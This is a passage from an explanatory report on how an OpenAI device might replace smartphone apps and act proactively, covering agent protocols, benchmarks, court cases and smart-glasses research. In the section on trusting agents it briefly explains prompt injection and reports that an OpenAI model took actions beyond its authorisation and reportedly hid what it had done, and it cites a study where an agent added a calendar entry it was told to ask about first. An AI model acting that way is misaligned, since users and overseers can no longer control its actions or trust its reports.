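| Altman's description | Not stated | Implied by "smartphone" | Expected of new devices in general | Yes, AI takes the initiative | None |
| Speaker | None | Portable, with a battery | Camera, microphones and other sensors | For tasks that work by voice | First shipments at the end of 2026, launch in early 2027 |
| Phone | Probably | Yes | Camera meant to help AI read its surroundings | Possibly; the operating system is unknown | Late 2027 or 2028 |
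| Glasses, pin or recorder | Unknown | Yes | Context-aware prototypes | Unknown | None |
| Fadell's companion gadget | None | Yes | Location, microphones, cameras and more | Only with a phone | None |

The speaker matches part of the description well. It would listen and look around, and it could handle some requests without the user opening an app. Edwards writes that OpenAI hopes its device will overtake the iPhone as the most popular consumer electronics product. Someone who expected that might call even a small, doughnut-shaped speaker the successor to the phone.

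But people use phones to look at maps, read messages, watch videos and take photographs, and a device without a screen would be missing the display they need for these. They also make private calls on trains and type when they don't want to speak. A speaker could replace a phone for some tasks at home, but its owner would keep the phone for everything else. Fadell's gadget would be even less of a replacement, since it would need a phone to connect to the network.

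The timing also makes the speaker an unlikely match for the proposal. When Altman met the executives on October 31, the speaker's first factory shipments were reportedly about two months away. By that stage a company has normally settled the design, chosen the main parts and prepared the assembly line. Samsung could have helped with a later version or supplied memory, but it was too late to develop the first version jointly. If Financial News meant the speaker when it linked Altman's wish to OpenAI's existing device, it was probably mistaken.

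A later mobile device is more plausible. A phone fits "the next version of the smartphone", and a 2028 launch would leave time to bring in a partner. Kuo's argument about controlling the operating system also fits a product in which AI does the work of apps. A wearable could fit too, though glasses are unlikely given what Altman told Samsung about how they make him feel in conversation.

The reported phone project still doesn't closely match the proposal for a joint device. OpenAI seems to have chosen a chip supplier and an assembler without Samsung, and the November reports do not name Samsung as a partner. Those reports appeared less than three weeks after the meeting, so they can't rule out a change of plan. Samsung might join for a second model or for a version sold under its own name, but no report describes either arrangement.

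Altman may instead have been making a prediction about the industry, with no particular product in mind. If so, his wish to work with Samsung was an invitation to talk, and the two companies would have to decide later what to make. This would explain the missing terms and why nothing he said clearly matches the leaked details of OpenAI's own products.

The evidence favours this last explanation over a later mobile device, though not by much, and the two could easily merge. If Samsung took up the idea, a phone or wearable for 2028 or later would be an obvious place to start. A report that Samsung was helping to design such a product, not just selling parts for it, would be the first good evidence that Altman's remark had become a project.

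## How could an assistant replace separate apps?

Altman told Samsung's executives that in the next version of the smartphone, AI rather than apps would take the initiative. Whatever the device, the AI would have to do the work that apps do now, including the work people don't see on the screen.

The interface of a train company's app, for instance, shows the timetable and the ticket, and the passenger's account identifies who is travelling. The app also uses data that only the company holds, such as which seats are free, and takes payment. Through it, the company can contact the customer directly, perhaps to offer an upgrade or sell a hotel room.

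An assistant could replace an app's interface fairly easily. It can call the service directly, operate the app's screen as a person would, or generate a new interface for the task. But a train company, for example, would still hold the seat data and the power to issue tickets, and it will also want to keep its direct relationship with customers. Replacing apps therefore mostly means replacing the front ends of businesses that continue to provide the service.

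### Calling a service directly

The tidiest method is for the assistant to use a service directly, without going through the app's screen. The service publishes a list of actions that other software may request, and the assistant requests the ones it needs. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, is a common format for these lists and requests.

A company that wants to take part runs a program called an MCP server. When an assistant connects, the server sends it a list of "tools", each with a name, a plain-language description and the inputs it needs. A tool for changing a booking might need a booking number and a new departure time. The model reads the descriptions, picks a tool and fills in the inputs, and the assistant's software sends the request. The server carries it out and returns a result, which the model uses to choose the next step. For anything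 involving an account, the user normally signs in with the service first and grants the assistant limited access, so the assistant never holds the password.

In October 2025, OpenAI introduced apps in ChatGPT, which are built on MCP. The service behind an app can also return an interface element, such as a map or a list of hotels, that appears inside the conversation. Apple's App Intents do a similar job within the phone. Developers declare in an app's code which actions it offers, and Siri or the Shortcuts app can run them without the user opening the app. Android's equivalent is AppFunctions.

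This route needs the most agreement. The service has to build and maintain the interface, and the user has to connect an account. On a phone, Apple or Google also decides which assistants may call the functions that apps declare.

The assistant fails mainly when a service hasn't listed an action the user needs, because it can only request listed actions. For example, a train company might publish a timetable search but no way to claim a refund. The model can also fill in a valid but wrong value, such as the wrong date, and the server will accept it because the request is properly formed.

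### Operating the screen

An agent can also use an existing app. It takes a screenshot, and the model identifies what is on it and chooses an action, such as tapping a button or typing a name. Software on the device performs the action and takes another screenshot, and the cycle repeats until the model marks the task as done.

Comet, a web browser from the AI search company Perplexity, has an optional assistant that works this way. The assistant takes screenshots of the browser on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the page (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*).

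The service doesn't have to build anything or even know about the agent, which is the main attraction of this approach. The user and the maker of the operating system must both consent, because one program has to see and control another. Computers generally allow this, but Apple doesn't let ordinary iPhone apps operate each other. A company that wanted a screen-operating assistant on a phone would therefore find it much easier to build on Android or write its own operating system.

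However, an assistant that relies on screens is easily disrupted. A redesign can move a button, a pop-up can cover it, or the site may ask for a fresh login or a test meant to keep software out. Researchers have built a test for such problems called AgentHijack. According to *Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026), it adds nine kinds of disturbance to computer tasks, including pop-ups, changes of resolution and competing apps.

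An agent may not need the screen for most tasks. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) tested phone agents that type commands to Android instead of tapping, and found that commands could solve 103 of the 116 tasks in AndroidWorld, a standard test, while the other 13 required the screen. Those agents had a developer's access to the phone, which an ordinary assistant wouldn't get, but the result suggests that an assistant could keep screen operation as a fallback. *Hybrid Computer Use* (2026) proposes a single interface that combines programmatic and visual control.

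### Generating an interface for the task

The assistant can also make a temporary screen. It collects the relevant data, such as four later trains and their prices. The model then determines the layout, and the device draws a short list with a button beside each train. When the user taps a button, the assistant sends the choice to the train company, and the screen can disappear.

According to *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its September 2026 model, ChatGPT users can already have the model create and host whole web apps from a prompt.

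A generated interface still needs one of the other two routes to fetch the data and carry out the user's choice, so the same people have to consent. It also adds a new source of mistakes. The model might leave out a booking fee or put the wrong price beside a train, and the train company would have no chance to check the screen before its customer saw it. People also get used to where things are in an app, which they can't do if the layout changes with every request.

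It is useless without a screen, so a screenless speaker like the one OpenAI is reportedly making would have to list the four trains aloud.

### Rebooking a train, step by step

Suppose someone is stuck in a meeting and asks the assistant to move their 5:10 train to one after seven and tell Maya they'll be late. A careful assistant might handle it like this:

1. It looks up today's booking through the train company's published interface. If it finds two bookings, it asks which one the user means.
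2. It reads the ticket's conditions and searches for trains after seven, with the cost of changing to each.
3. It prepares the change without submitting it and shows the user the new time, the extra cost and whether the new ticket is refundable.
4. The user approves, and the assistant submits the change. The train company charges the stored card and returns a new ticket.
5. The assistant fetches the booking again to check that the new ticket exists and the old one is cancelled.
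6. It works out which Maya the user means, probably from the calendar, and drafts a message with the new arrival time. It sends the message if the user has already approved the wording or allowed messages of this kind.
7. It tells the user what it changed, what it cost and what it told Maya.

The order matters because if the assistant wrote to Maya before the train company confirmed the change, a failed payment would make the message false. The check in step 5 matters even more. If the connection drops just after the assistant submits the payment, it can't tell whether the company received the request, and trying again may buy a second ticket. A well-designed published interface attaches a unique number to each request so that the company can recognise a repeat. An agent working through the screen has to check the list of bookings instead.

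If the train company has no published interface, the assistant has to do most of these steps by operating the app. The single step "searches for trains after seven" then takes a dozen taps.

### Small errors add up

Suppose a task takes 20 steps and the agent gets each one right 98% of the time. If the errors are independent and any one of them ruins the task, the chance of finishing correctly is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, so about one request in three would fail. To succeed nine times in ten, the agent would need to get each step right about 99.5% of the time.

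An agent that notices and repairs its mistakes completes many more tasks. If it repairs half of its mistakes, the effective reliability of each step rises to 99%, and it completes 82% of the tasks. If it repairs nine in ten, it completes 96%. Fetching the booking again in step 5 therefore makes the whole request more reliable with little extra work.

Current agents don't do enough to detect and repair their own errors. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of long computer tasks, they spent under 7% of their effort on this. *AndroidFlux* (2026) started phone agents after a first error had already occurred. The best of four specialised agents recovered in 54 of 80 cases, and another, FinalRun, in only 33.

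The calculation also fits the results on long tasks surprisingly well. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 completed 83.5% of the tasks in an older test, OSWorld-Verified, where a task takes roughly 30 steps, which implies a success rate of about 99.4% per step. At that rate, it should finish about 15% of tasks with 318 steps, the average number of calls a closely related model needed in OSWorld 2.0. It finished 20.6% of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0.

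The match is partly luck, because the two tests contain different kinds of work, and real steps depend on one another and vary in importance. OSWorld 2.0 also found that agents failed mostly by forgetting a condition the user had set, missing an email that arrived halfway through, guessing when they should have asked, or not checking the result, rather than by clicking or typing incorrectly. An assistant could make any of these mistakes with the train request. The user said "after seven", but an assistant that has spent 15 steps comparing prices might forget that and book the 6:40 because it is cheaper.

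### How well agents do now

Researchers most often test phone agents with AndroidWorld, a Google DeepMind benchmark of 116 tasks, such as adding a contact or an event, across 20 real apps. According to *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), the apps run on a simulated Pixel 6 with a fixed version of Android, and a program checks the state of the phone afterwards to see whether the agent did the task. People succeeded at about 80% of the tasks when the test was new, and the best agents now do about as well.

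Simulated phones turn out to be easy, however. *HyMobileAgent* (2026) compared agents on AndroidWorld with the same agents on HyMobileWorld, a test on physical phones in Chinese settings:

| Agent | AndroidWorld | Real phones |
|---|---|---|
| HyMobileAgent | 82.6% | 42.0% |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 71.5% | 44.7% |
| UI-Venus 1.5 A3B | 77.6% | 9.7% |

The tasks differ as well as the phones, so real hardware doesn't explain the whole drop. Even so, the drop makes AndroidWorld a poor guide to how well an assistant would work on a stranger's phone. Results from MobileWorld, a harder simulated test, support this. *OpenMobile-2* (2026) describes MobileWorld as emphasising long tasks that cross several apps, and the highest leaderboard score that *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* reported in June was 52.1%.

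Even on AndroidWorld, scores depend on who runs the test. FinalRun's developer reported 97.4%, but *AndroidFlux* reran the agent in its own setup and got 71.6%. Most of the general models in these comparisons are several releases old, and their successors probably do better.

AI agents have been tested on computer tasks for longer. OSWorld, a benchmark from 2024, has 369 tasks on an Ubuntu desktop, which typically take a person about two minutes. People completed 72.4% of them and the best model at the time completed 12.2%, according to *Desktop-Delta Bench*. By July 2026 the leading agents exceeded 85% on the revised version, OSWorld-Verified, beating the human baseline on short tasks about the size of rebooking a train.

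OSWorld 2.0 replaced these with 108 longer tasks that take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. In one, an expense claim, the agent has to find the right amount among messy receipts, trace the order through email and a bank account, react to a new message and ask the user about an inconsistency. The test gives a strict score for tasks completed in full and a partial score for the share of checkpoints reached.

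The best model in June, Claude Opus 4.8, had a strict score of 20.6% and a partial score of 54.8%. By late November, Steel.dev's tracker listed a strict score of 32.0% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 41.7%, but with modified tasks and grading. GPT-6 Astra had a partial score of 72.6% on the tasks that work offline, with no strict score.

The strict score is the relevant one for an assistant that acts on someone's behalf. If the assistant finds a train, chooses a seat and fills in the form but doesn't pay, the passenger has no ticket. Some partly finished jobs are still useful, such as a draft expense claim, but the user has to find out which part is missing.

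Agents have become faster, too. According to *cua-speedrun* (2026), earlier work on the original OSWorld found that agents were slower than people. Fortune (2026) quotes OpenAI's Greg Brockman saying that GPT-6 Astra fills out forms and navigates web pages "often at superhuman speed". In OpenAI's simulation, the model took about 40 minutes per OSWorld 2.0 task, compared with 75 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

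OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November, lists computer use among the improvements in its newest models. That same month, the research group Epoch AI gave GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and four other models tasks from its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Most of what people do with their phones is much easier than those tasks.

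### The Rabbit r1

The startup Rabbit tried to sell an app-replacing device before the models were ready. In January 2024 it announced the r1, a $199 orange handheld with a small screen, a camera and a button to press while speaking. The company said its "large action model" had learned to operate apps the way people do, so owners could ask for a taxi or a meal and the r1 would order it.

When it went on sale that spring, the r1 could connect to four services: Spotify, Uber, the food delivery company DoorDash and the image generator Midjourney. Owners signed in to them through Rabbit's website, and Rabbit operated the services from its own servers. Reviewers found that requests often failed and that a phone did nearly everything better. Rabbit released an agent for general websites later that year, but most people had already formed an opinion of the product.

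Models have improved greatly since then. In 2024 the best one failed seven out of eight tasks in the OSWorld benchmark, so no startup could have delivered what Rabbit promised. Many services now also publish interfaces for assistants, so a newcomer doesn't have to build each connection itself.

But progress in agents alone doesn't give anyone a reason to buy a new device. ChatGPT runs on the phones people already own, and phones have the screen, saved logins and payment system that an agent needs. OpenAI would have to offer something a phone app can't. Kuo argues for controlling the operating system, and Fadell argues for collecting context directly.

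### Can a service refuse?

Amazon has tried to stop Perplexity's assistant, Comet, from shopping in Amazon customers' accounts. The dispute became public in November 2025, according to *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* (Campbell, 2026). Amazon won a preliminary injunction in March 2026 that kept the assistant out, but the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned the injunction on August 4.

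Amazon had relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law, and a similar Californian law. Both apply to a person who accesses a computer without authorisation. The judges held that Comet's assistant is a tool and that the shopper using it is the person accessing Amazon. Rijo explains that Perplexity receives screenshots and sends back instructions, but its servers never contact Amazon's directly. According to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026), the court also wrote that an injunction would "impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

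Amazon then asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*), calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless." On September 10 the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case isn't over, because the appeals court decided only the injunction and sent the rest back to the lower court.

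The decision helps anyone building a screen-operating assistant, but it is narrow. Amazon can still set rules in its terms of service, and the ruling doesn't require it to make its site easy for agents to use. The reasoning also depends on where the software runs. Comet is a browser on the shopper's own computer, but a small speaker might browse through its maker's data centre, as Rabbit's device did. The maker's servers would then be contacting the shop, so OpenAI couldn't count on the same result for such a device.

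Services may agree to work with assistants without a court ordering them to. A small hotel has good reason to welcome an assistant that brings in guests. Amazon has less to gain, because customers already come to it directly and it earns money from what they see while they browse. Assistants will most likely work smoothly with companies that need customers but badly with those that already have them, so people would still need several of the apps they use most.

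### Trusting an agent with an account

An agent has to read emails and web pages that strangers wrote. Its language model receives this text together with the user's request, and someone can plant wording in the text that the model mistakes for an instruction. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Developers train models to ignore planted instructions, which lowers the risk without removing it.

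Limiting what the agent can do afterwards is a more dependable defence. For example, an assistant that has just read a stranger's email could need its owner's approval before paying a new recipient. Such limits would make an assistant that manages someone's whole digital life less useful, because its usefulness comes from being able to read in one place and act in another.

Honest mistakes are also a problem when the agent can't undo them. It can redo a search for the wrong date, but it can't get the money back for a non-refundable ticket or take back a message Maya has read. The usual solution is to have the agent prepare everything but stop before the step that commits the user. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra makes sensible assumptions when a user doesn't reply but waits for an answer on "consequential decisions".

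That leaves the model to judge which decisions are consequential. A device maker could limit that judgement, for instance by requiring a fingerprint for every payment above a set amount. But if people had to approve every step, they might as well use the app, and they would probably end up approving requests without reading them.

A model may also knowingly go beyond what its owner allowed. Partly for this reason, OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model meant to do more complex work without human help. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization", according to the Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*. Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the model used third-party tools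 and services and took actions outside its assignment without asking permission. It also reportedly tried to hide what it had or hadn't done.

In OpenAI's defence, its tests caught the problem before the public got the model. The version it had released in September also did well. One test checked whether models given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. On OpenAI's internal benchmark for safety in computer use, where lower is better, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 22.0% and GPT-6 Astra scored 2.4%.

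But GPT-6.1 Astra came after those results and fell short. An assistant in someone's home would receive new models every few months, and its owner couldn't assume that each would respect limits as well as the one before. The false reports are especially troubling for a device without a screen. A phone owner who doubts the assistant can check the booking in the train company's app, but someone talking to a speaker can only rely on what the assistant says.

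## How could a device read its surroundings and decide when to speak?

The traveller had to ask for a later train, but Altman wants AI to take the initiative. His device would have to notice that the meeting was running late and decide whether to mention the train. *AI Smart Glasses for Wearable Intelligence* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that most AI systems still respond only to explicit questions or commands. Research prototypes are therefore the best guide to how such a device might work and whether people would tolerate it.

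### From sensors to a suggestion

*ProAgent* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the most complete prototypes. It combines AR glasses, which can show text over the wearer's view, with an Android phone and a separate computer that runs the AI model. Suppose a woman wearing the glasses leaves work and walks towards a subway station.

The motion sensor, satellite positioning and microphone run continuously because they need little power. The camera needs far more, so it normally takes one picture a minute. When she starts moving, or comes near a station, shop, restaurant or museum, it takes one every five seconds. Yang and colleagues had found that infrequent pictures did little harm while people stayed still but missed important moments once they moved.

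An ordinary smart speaker starts with a tiny detector that listens for one phrase, such as "Alexa", and ignores everything else. A proactive assistant has no phrase to wait for, so its detector has the harder task of picking out anything that might matter.

Next, a model that processes both pictures and text receives the latest picture, her location and movement, and a transcript of any conversation. It first writes a description of the scene, for instance that she is approaching the station entrance. Training it to start with this description slightly improved its timing and made its requests to outside services noticeably more accurate.

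The model also receives notes about her habits. She writes the first few herself, such as a preference for the metro, and the software infers others from what she says about its suggestions. If she says she doesn't care about bus times at a particular stop, it stores that preference with the location. The notes take up only 86 kilobytes. Without them, the system's combined score for catching the right moments and avoiding the wrong ones fell by 15%. But irrelevant notes made the predictions worse, so the software guesses the setting from the objects in view and supplies only the notes that apply there.

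A device can't easily learn from a user's reactions, because she might dismiss a useful suggestion when her hands are full or accept a useless one out of curiosity. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026) warns designers against treating every dismissal as a permanent preference and every acceptance as proof of benefit.

If the model predicts that she doesn't want help, nothing appears and the camera can slow down again. Otherwise it looks up the next train and drafts a message, which must pass two more checks. The software compares successive pictures to see whether she has kept looking at the same thing, since a passing glance is weak evidence of interest. It also discards messages that resemble recent ones. When Yang and colleagues removed these checks, the number of messages nearly doubled while the combined score hardly changed.

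The device also has to present its message in a suitable form. *Sensible Agent* (2025) collected 960 responses from 40 people and found that the form they preferred depended on the urgency, how much was going on around them and who else was present. A flashing line of text might suit a noisy platform but not a dinner. In Yang and colleagues' study, people preferred concrete facts, such as an arrival time, to being asked whether they needed help.

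### How much can stay on the device?

A device that recorded sound for 16 waking hours at 24 kilobits per second, which is enough for clear speech, would produce about 173 megabytes a day (16 × 3,600 × 24,000 ÷ 8 bytes), or 5 gigabytes a month. A mobile connection could carry that easily, but sending it would drain the battery, and a company's servers would receive everything said near the owner all day.

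Turning speech into text on the device saves bandwidth because text takes up much less data than audio. Even if people around the owner talked nonstop for 16 hours at 150 words a minute, the transcript would be 144,000 words, or less than a megabyte. However, a transcript can be just as sensitive as a recording.

Pictures take more storage. A camera taking one every five seconds would produce 11,520 in 16 hours, or about 1.2 gigabytes at 100 kilobytes each. At one picture a minute, the total would be under 100 megabytes.

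Small devices can already handle always-on listening. *Proactive Hearing Assistants that Isolate Egocentric Conversations* (2025) describes a model that picks out the voices of the people the device's wearer is talking to. It ran on a low-power board and took 8.9 milliseconds to process each 12.5 milliseconds of sound, so it could keep up with a conversation. A slower companion model, which tracks who is taking part, needed a laptop chip.

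Chen, Batchelder and colleagues (2025), in *LLAMAPIE*, built an assistant that whispers one to three words into its wearer's ear during a conversation. A model with one billion parameters (numbers adjusted during training) monitors the conversation for moments when the wearer needs help, and a model with eight billion generates the words. Both ran on a laptop with Apple's M2 chip, without a server.

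| Stage | Hardware in the test | Model size or memory | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolating nearby voices | Small embedded board | 86 MB of memory | 8.9 ms per 12.5 ms of sound |
| Choosing when to whisper | Apple M2 laptop chip | 1 billion parameters, 2.5 GB | 38.7 tokens a second |
| Writing the whispered words | Apple M2 laptop chip | 8 billion parameters, 8.9 GB | 14.2 tokens a second |
| Interpreting a scene and planning help | Nvidia Jetson Orin board | 4 billion parameters | 3.89 seconds |
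| The same task | Server graphics processors | 4 billion parameters | 0.52 seconds |

Phones usually have between 8 and 16 gigabytes of memory, so the eight-billion-parameter model would leave little room for anything else on many of them. Storing its parameters less precisely could roughly halve the memory it needs, usually with some loss of quality. Earbuds or a pendant would have room for little beyond the first stage and would depend on a phone or a server for the rest. These are 2025 prototypes, and newer small models can do more in the same memory.

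The acceptable delay depends on the situation. The people who tested ProAgent marked the period in which each suggestion would have been welcome, and these periods averaged 2.8 minutes. Four seconds of processing matters little over that length of time, and neither does the network delay, which ranged from 0.3 seconds in an office to 0.7 seconds in the subway. In a conversation, though, the subject can change in four seconds.

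Power is a bigger obstacle for anything worn all day. Yang and colleagues report that ProAgent increased hourly battery use by 4.2% on the phone and 12.1% on the glasses, compared with leaving them idle. If those figures are shares of a full charge, ProAgent alone would drain the glasses in about eight hours. The prototype needed external battery packs for longer sessions.

Some stages need an internet connection however powerful the device's chip is, because live train times and shop prices are on other companies' servers. ProAgent's developers note that it can run on personal devices without the cloud, which would keep the user's data local. But their version identifies nearby places through Google's mapping services, so the wearer's location still leaves the device. A maker that advertised "on-device processing" would have to specify which stages run on the device.

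### When is an interruption worth it?

A proactive assistant should speak when the expected benefit exceeds the harm of interrupting, according to *From Seeing to Acting* (2026), another survey of smart glasses. Let p be the probability that the user wants help, b the benefit if they do and c the harm if they don't. If staying silent has a value of zero, speaking has an expected value of p × b − (1 − p) × c, which is positive when p is greater than c/(b + c).

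If a useless interruption does as much harm as a useful one does good, the assistant should speak only when it is more than 50% sure the interruption will be useful. A warning about the last train home might be worth ten times the annoyance of a false alarm, which lowers the threshold to 1/11, or about 9%. A remark during a job interview might do four times as much harm if useless as it would do good if useful, which raises the threshold to 80%. The assistant must therefore estimate the harm of interrupting as well as what the user wants.

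*ProMemAssist* (Pu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes glasses that modelled what the wearer was holding in working memory, the small amount of information a person can keep in mind at once. The glasses tried to weigh the value of help against the disruption it would cause. In a test with 12 people, this made the assistance more selective.

But even an accurate detector can be a nuisance, because most moments don't call for help. Suppose the assistant could speak at 1,000 moments in a day, and only 10 merit a suggestion. A detector that catches 9 of those 10 and wrongly speaks at 2% of the other 990 makes about 20 useless suggestions, or one every 48 minutes of a 16-hour day. Fewer than a third of its suggestions are useful, even though it classifies almost 98% of the moments correctly.

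By the rule above, such an assistant does more harm than good unless the benefit of a useful suggestion is at least 2.2 times the harm of a useless one. Catching every good moment instead of nine in ten would barely help. To make half of the interruptions useful, the developer would have to reduce the error rate on ordinary moments from 2% to 0.9%.

A second check can do much of this. If it removed 80% of the false alarms and kept 90% of the good suggestions, it would leave 8 useful interruptions and 4 useless ones for the day. In Chen and colleagues' assistant, the larger model provides this check, because it can stay silent after the smaller one triggers it. In recordings of 100 mock job interviews, the small model triggered the large one 222 times, and the large one responded only 101 times.

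A crude limit on how often the device speaks also works. *Memento* (2026), a wearable memory aid, gave at most one unprompted reminder every 24 hours during its trial. That keeps the nuisance small, but an assistant couldn't manage someone's life with one unprompted remark a day.

The assistant can also save a suggestion for later. A recommendation for Saturday's dinner is just as useful after the user finishes work, when an interruption is much less disruptive. The assistant only has to weigh help against what the user is doing now if that help will expire soon, such as a warning that a platform gate is closing.

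### How people responded in tests

Early research mostly tested whether models could recognise a chance to help. *Proactive Agent* (2024) tested models on 233 real events from people's computers and found that the models often offered unnecessary help. *ContextAgent* (2025) extended the idea to smart glasses and earphones, and introduced a benchmark covering nine kinds of everyday situation.

In *ProAgentBench*, Tang, Tang and colleagues (2026) object that ContextAgent relies on invented scenarios. They recorded more than 500 hours of real computer use, mostly by students, and assumed that people needed help when they turned to an AI model. GPT-4o-mini caught 96.2% of these moments, but only 52.7% of its interventions came at one of them. These figures and its overall accuracy of 54.9% imply that it would have spoken at about 86% of the moments when the person hadn't sought help.

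Training on 741 real examples raised the accuracy of a small Llama model from 57.3% to 74.0%. The same number of AI-written examples raised it only to 62.1%, perhaps because real requests come in bursts that the artificial data didn't reproduce. Even for the model trained on real examples, the scores imply false alarms at about 47% of moments without a request.

That is far worse than the 2% in the example above, but the comparison isn't quite fair. Tang and colleagues deliberately chose moments that resembled real requests and left out easy ones, such as periods of inactivity. The models are also old now. The test doesn't directly measure whether people would have welcomed the help, because someone who opens a chatbot might still have disliked an unrequested suggestion a minute earlier.

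ProAgent's developers had twenty volunteers record 92 hours of daily life in five cities and mark when they would have wanted assistance. The volunteers then rated suggestions the system had made from such recordings. 75% found the suggestions useful, and 85% said they would use the system in daily life. None called it intrusive, though a quarter were neutral. These results are encouraging, but the volunteers were young, with an average age of 24. They also rated the suggestions afterwards, which is easier than receiving them while busy.

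Chen and colleagues tested their whispering assistant in live conversations. Fifteen people studied a topic for a few minutes and then answered questions about it:

| Condition | Correct answers | Average time before answering | Disruption, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 37.0% | 3.3 seconds | Not rated |
| Whispered help, unrequested | 86.7% | 4.9 seconds | 2.4 |
| Asking GPT-4o on a screen | 88.9% | 13.4 seconds | 4.7 |

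The proactive assistant helped about as much as the chatbot and was much less disruptive. However, the setting favoured it, because two of the three questions in each conversation were difficult and the wearer was likely to need help. People need help far less often in ordinary conversation, so the base-rate problem applies there.

The strongest evidence for waiting comes from *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026), in which 30 students and professionals familiar with AI responded to written scenarios. They accepted correct work in only 26.7% of responses when it competed with what the user was doing. They accepted work done during an inactive period in 97.8% of responses, even when it needed correcting the next morning. When immediate help would take ten minutes to review and conflicted with nothing, 64.4% of responses still favored having it later.

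The same people reacted badly when an agent exceeded its permission. In one scenario, a user told the agent to ask before adding anything to the calendar, and it later added a study session without asking. The session was correct and caused no conflict, but such lapses lowered trust by an average of 1.86 points on a five-point scale. Good behaviour afterwards restored only 1.27 points. The cost c should therefore include both the user's immediate annoyance and the suggestions they will reject later.

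Current models are poor at this kind of restraint. Oh and colleagues tested 23 combinations of models and agent software in simulated weeks. The best model, Claude Opus 5, put urgent work first and postponed competing work correctly 51.7% of the time, and no other model reached 20%. Giving GPT-5.6 Sol more time to reason improved its work but did little to make it agree with users about how far to go without asking.

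Longer trials are rare. In *HiMe* (2026), nine people used a health assistant for two months and rated its proactive features 4.56 out of 5. They said its reports on sleep and recovery drew their attention to data they had ignored. The group was small and self-selected. The reports could also wait, so the assistant didn't have to judge whether to interrupt a conversation.

People are happiest with help that arrives during a pause, which weakens the case for selling a device that watches all day, because an assistant could prepare much of that help from email, a calendar and a smartwatch. A camera and an always-on microphone are most useful for help that has to arrive immediately, which is also where mistakes annoy people most.

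### Where should the sensors go?

The form of the device determines both what it can notice and how much a bad suggestion costs.

| Form | What it can sense | How it delivers a suggestion | Main intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pocket device | Location and movement; muffled sound and no view while put away | Vibration or sound | Small, until the owner takes it out |
| Pendant or pin | Clear sound and a view from the chest | Aloud, or through earbuds | A camera faces anyone in front of the wearer |
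| Earbuds | Speech and head movement, usually no pictures | A private whisper | The wearer is half-listening to something else |
| Glasses | Sound and nearly the wearer's own view | Quiet sound or text on the lens | A camera at eye level, and text that draws the eyes away |
| Home speaker | Sound in a room, and pictures if it has a camera | Aloud | Everyone present hears it, and it monitors visitors too |

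Earbuds could reasonably speak on weaker evidence than a speaker, because a whisper that only the owner hears is less disruptive than a remark to the whole room. The reported OpenAI speaker, with its camera and microphones, would also have to work out who a suggestion was for. But it could stay plugged in at home, which avoids the battery problem that limits glasses.

Glasses have the best view of what the wearer is doing, but they still miss some of it. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* cites an earlier prototype, Satori, whose guidance could stop matching the task when the wearer did something off camera. Asking the wearer to confirm each step would fix that but cause more interruptions. A chest camera may capture less of what interests the wearer, though some of ProAgent's volunteers used one because it could record for longer.

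A pocket device is the least intrusive and the easiest to ignore. One participant in the *Memento* trial said they missed calendar reminders because their phone was often silent or put away.

### The Humane AI Pin and the glasses that sell

People often cite the Humane AI Pin as a warning about new forms of AI hardware. It cost $699, plus $24 a month, and attached to clothing with a magnet. Owners tapped it and spoke, and it replied aloud or projected text onto their palm with a laser. Its camera and built-in phone connection were meant to let people leave their phones at home. Reviewers in 2024 complained that it was slow, ran hot and often gave wrong answers. After the company's sale to HP, the pins lost their connection at the end of February 2025, and most functions stopped working because they depended on servers.

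The pin's failure is weak evidence against proactive assistance, since the pin mostly waited for its owner to tap it. It is better evidence that people won't pay for a second device that does a phone's work badly.

Smart glasses have done far better. Shipments of AI glasses rose 263% in the first half of 2026 compared with a year earlier, according to Counterpoint Research figures cited in Horne's *The smart glasses market has more than doubled in the last year* (2026). Models without a display made up 96% of shipments, and Meta sold 94% of those. Engage's *Meta guida il mercato degli AI glasses* (2026) reports 4.2 million units, but growth of only 127% and an 81.3% share for Meta. The two sets of figures probably count different products. Either way, the market is growing fast from a small base compared with phones, which ship around a billion units a year.

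The growth may be slowing. Counterpoint's figures for glasses without a display show a rise of 258% over a year but only 22% over the previous six months, so most of the jump came in late 2025. In October, KSL's *Ray-Ban maker's shares jump as strong eyewear sales temper AI glasses worries* reported signs that growth was slowing at EssilorLuxottica, which makes Meta's glasses. The company's wearables revenue had risen 20%, according to EconoTimes' *EssilorLuxottica Reports 20% Wearables Growth as Privacy Scrutiny Builds* (2026), though that category also includes glasses that help people hear.

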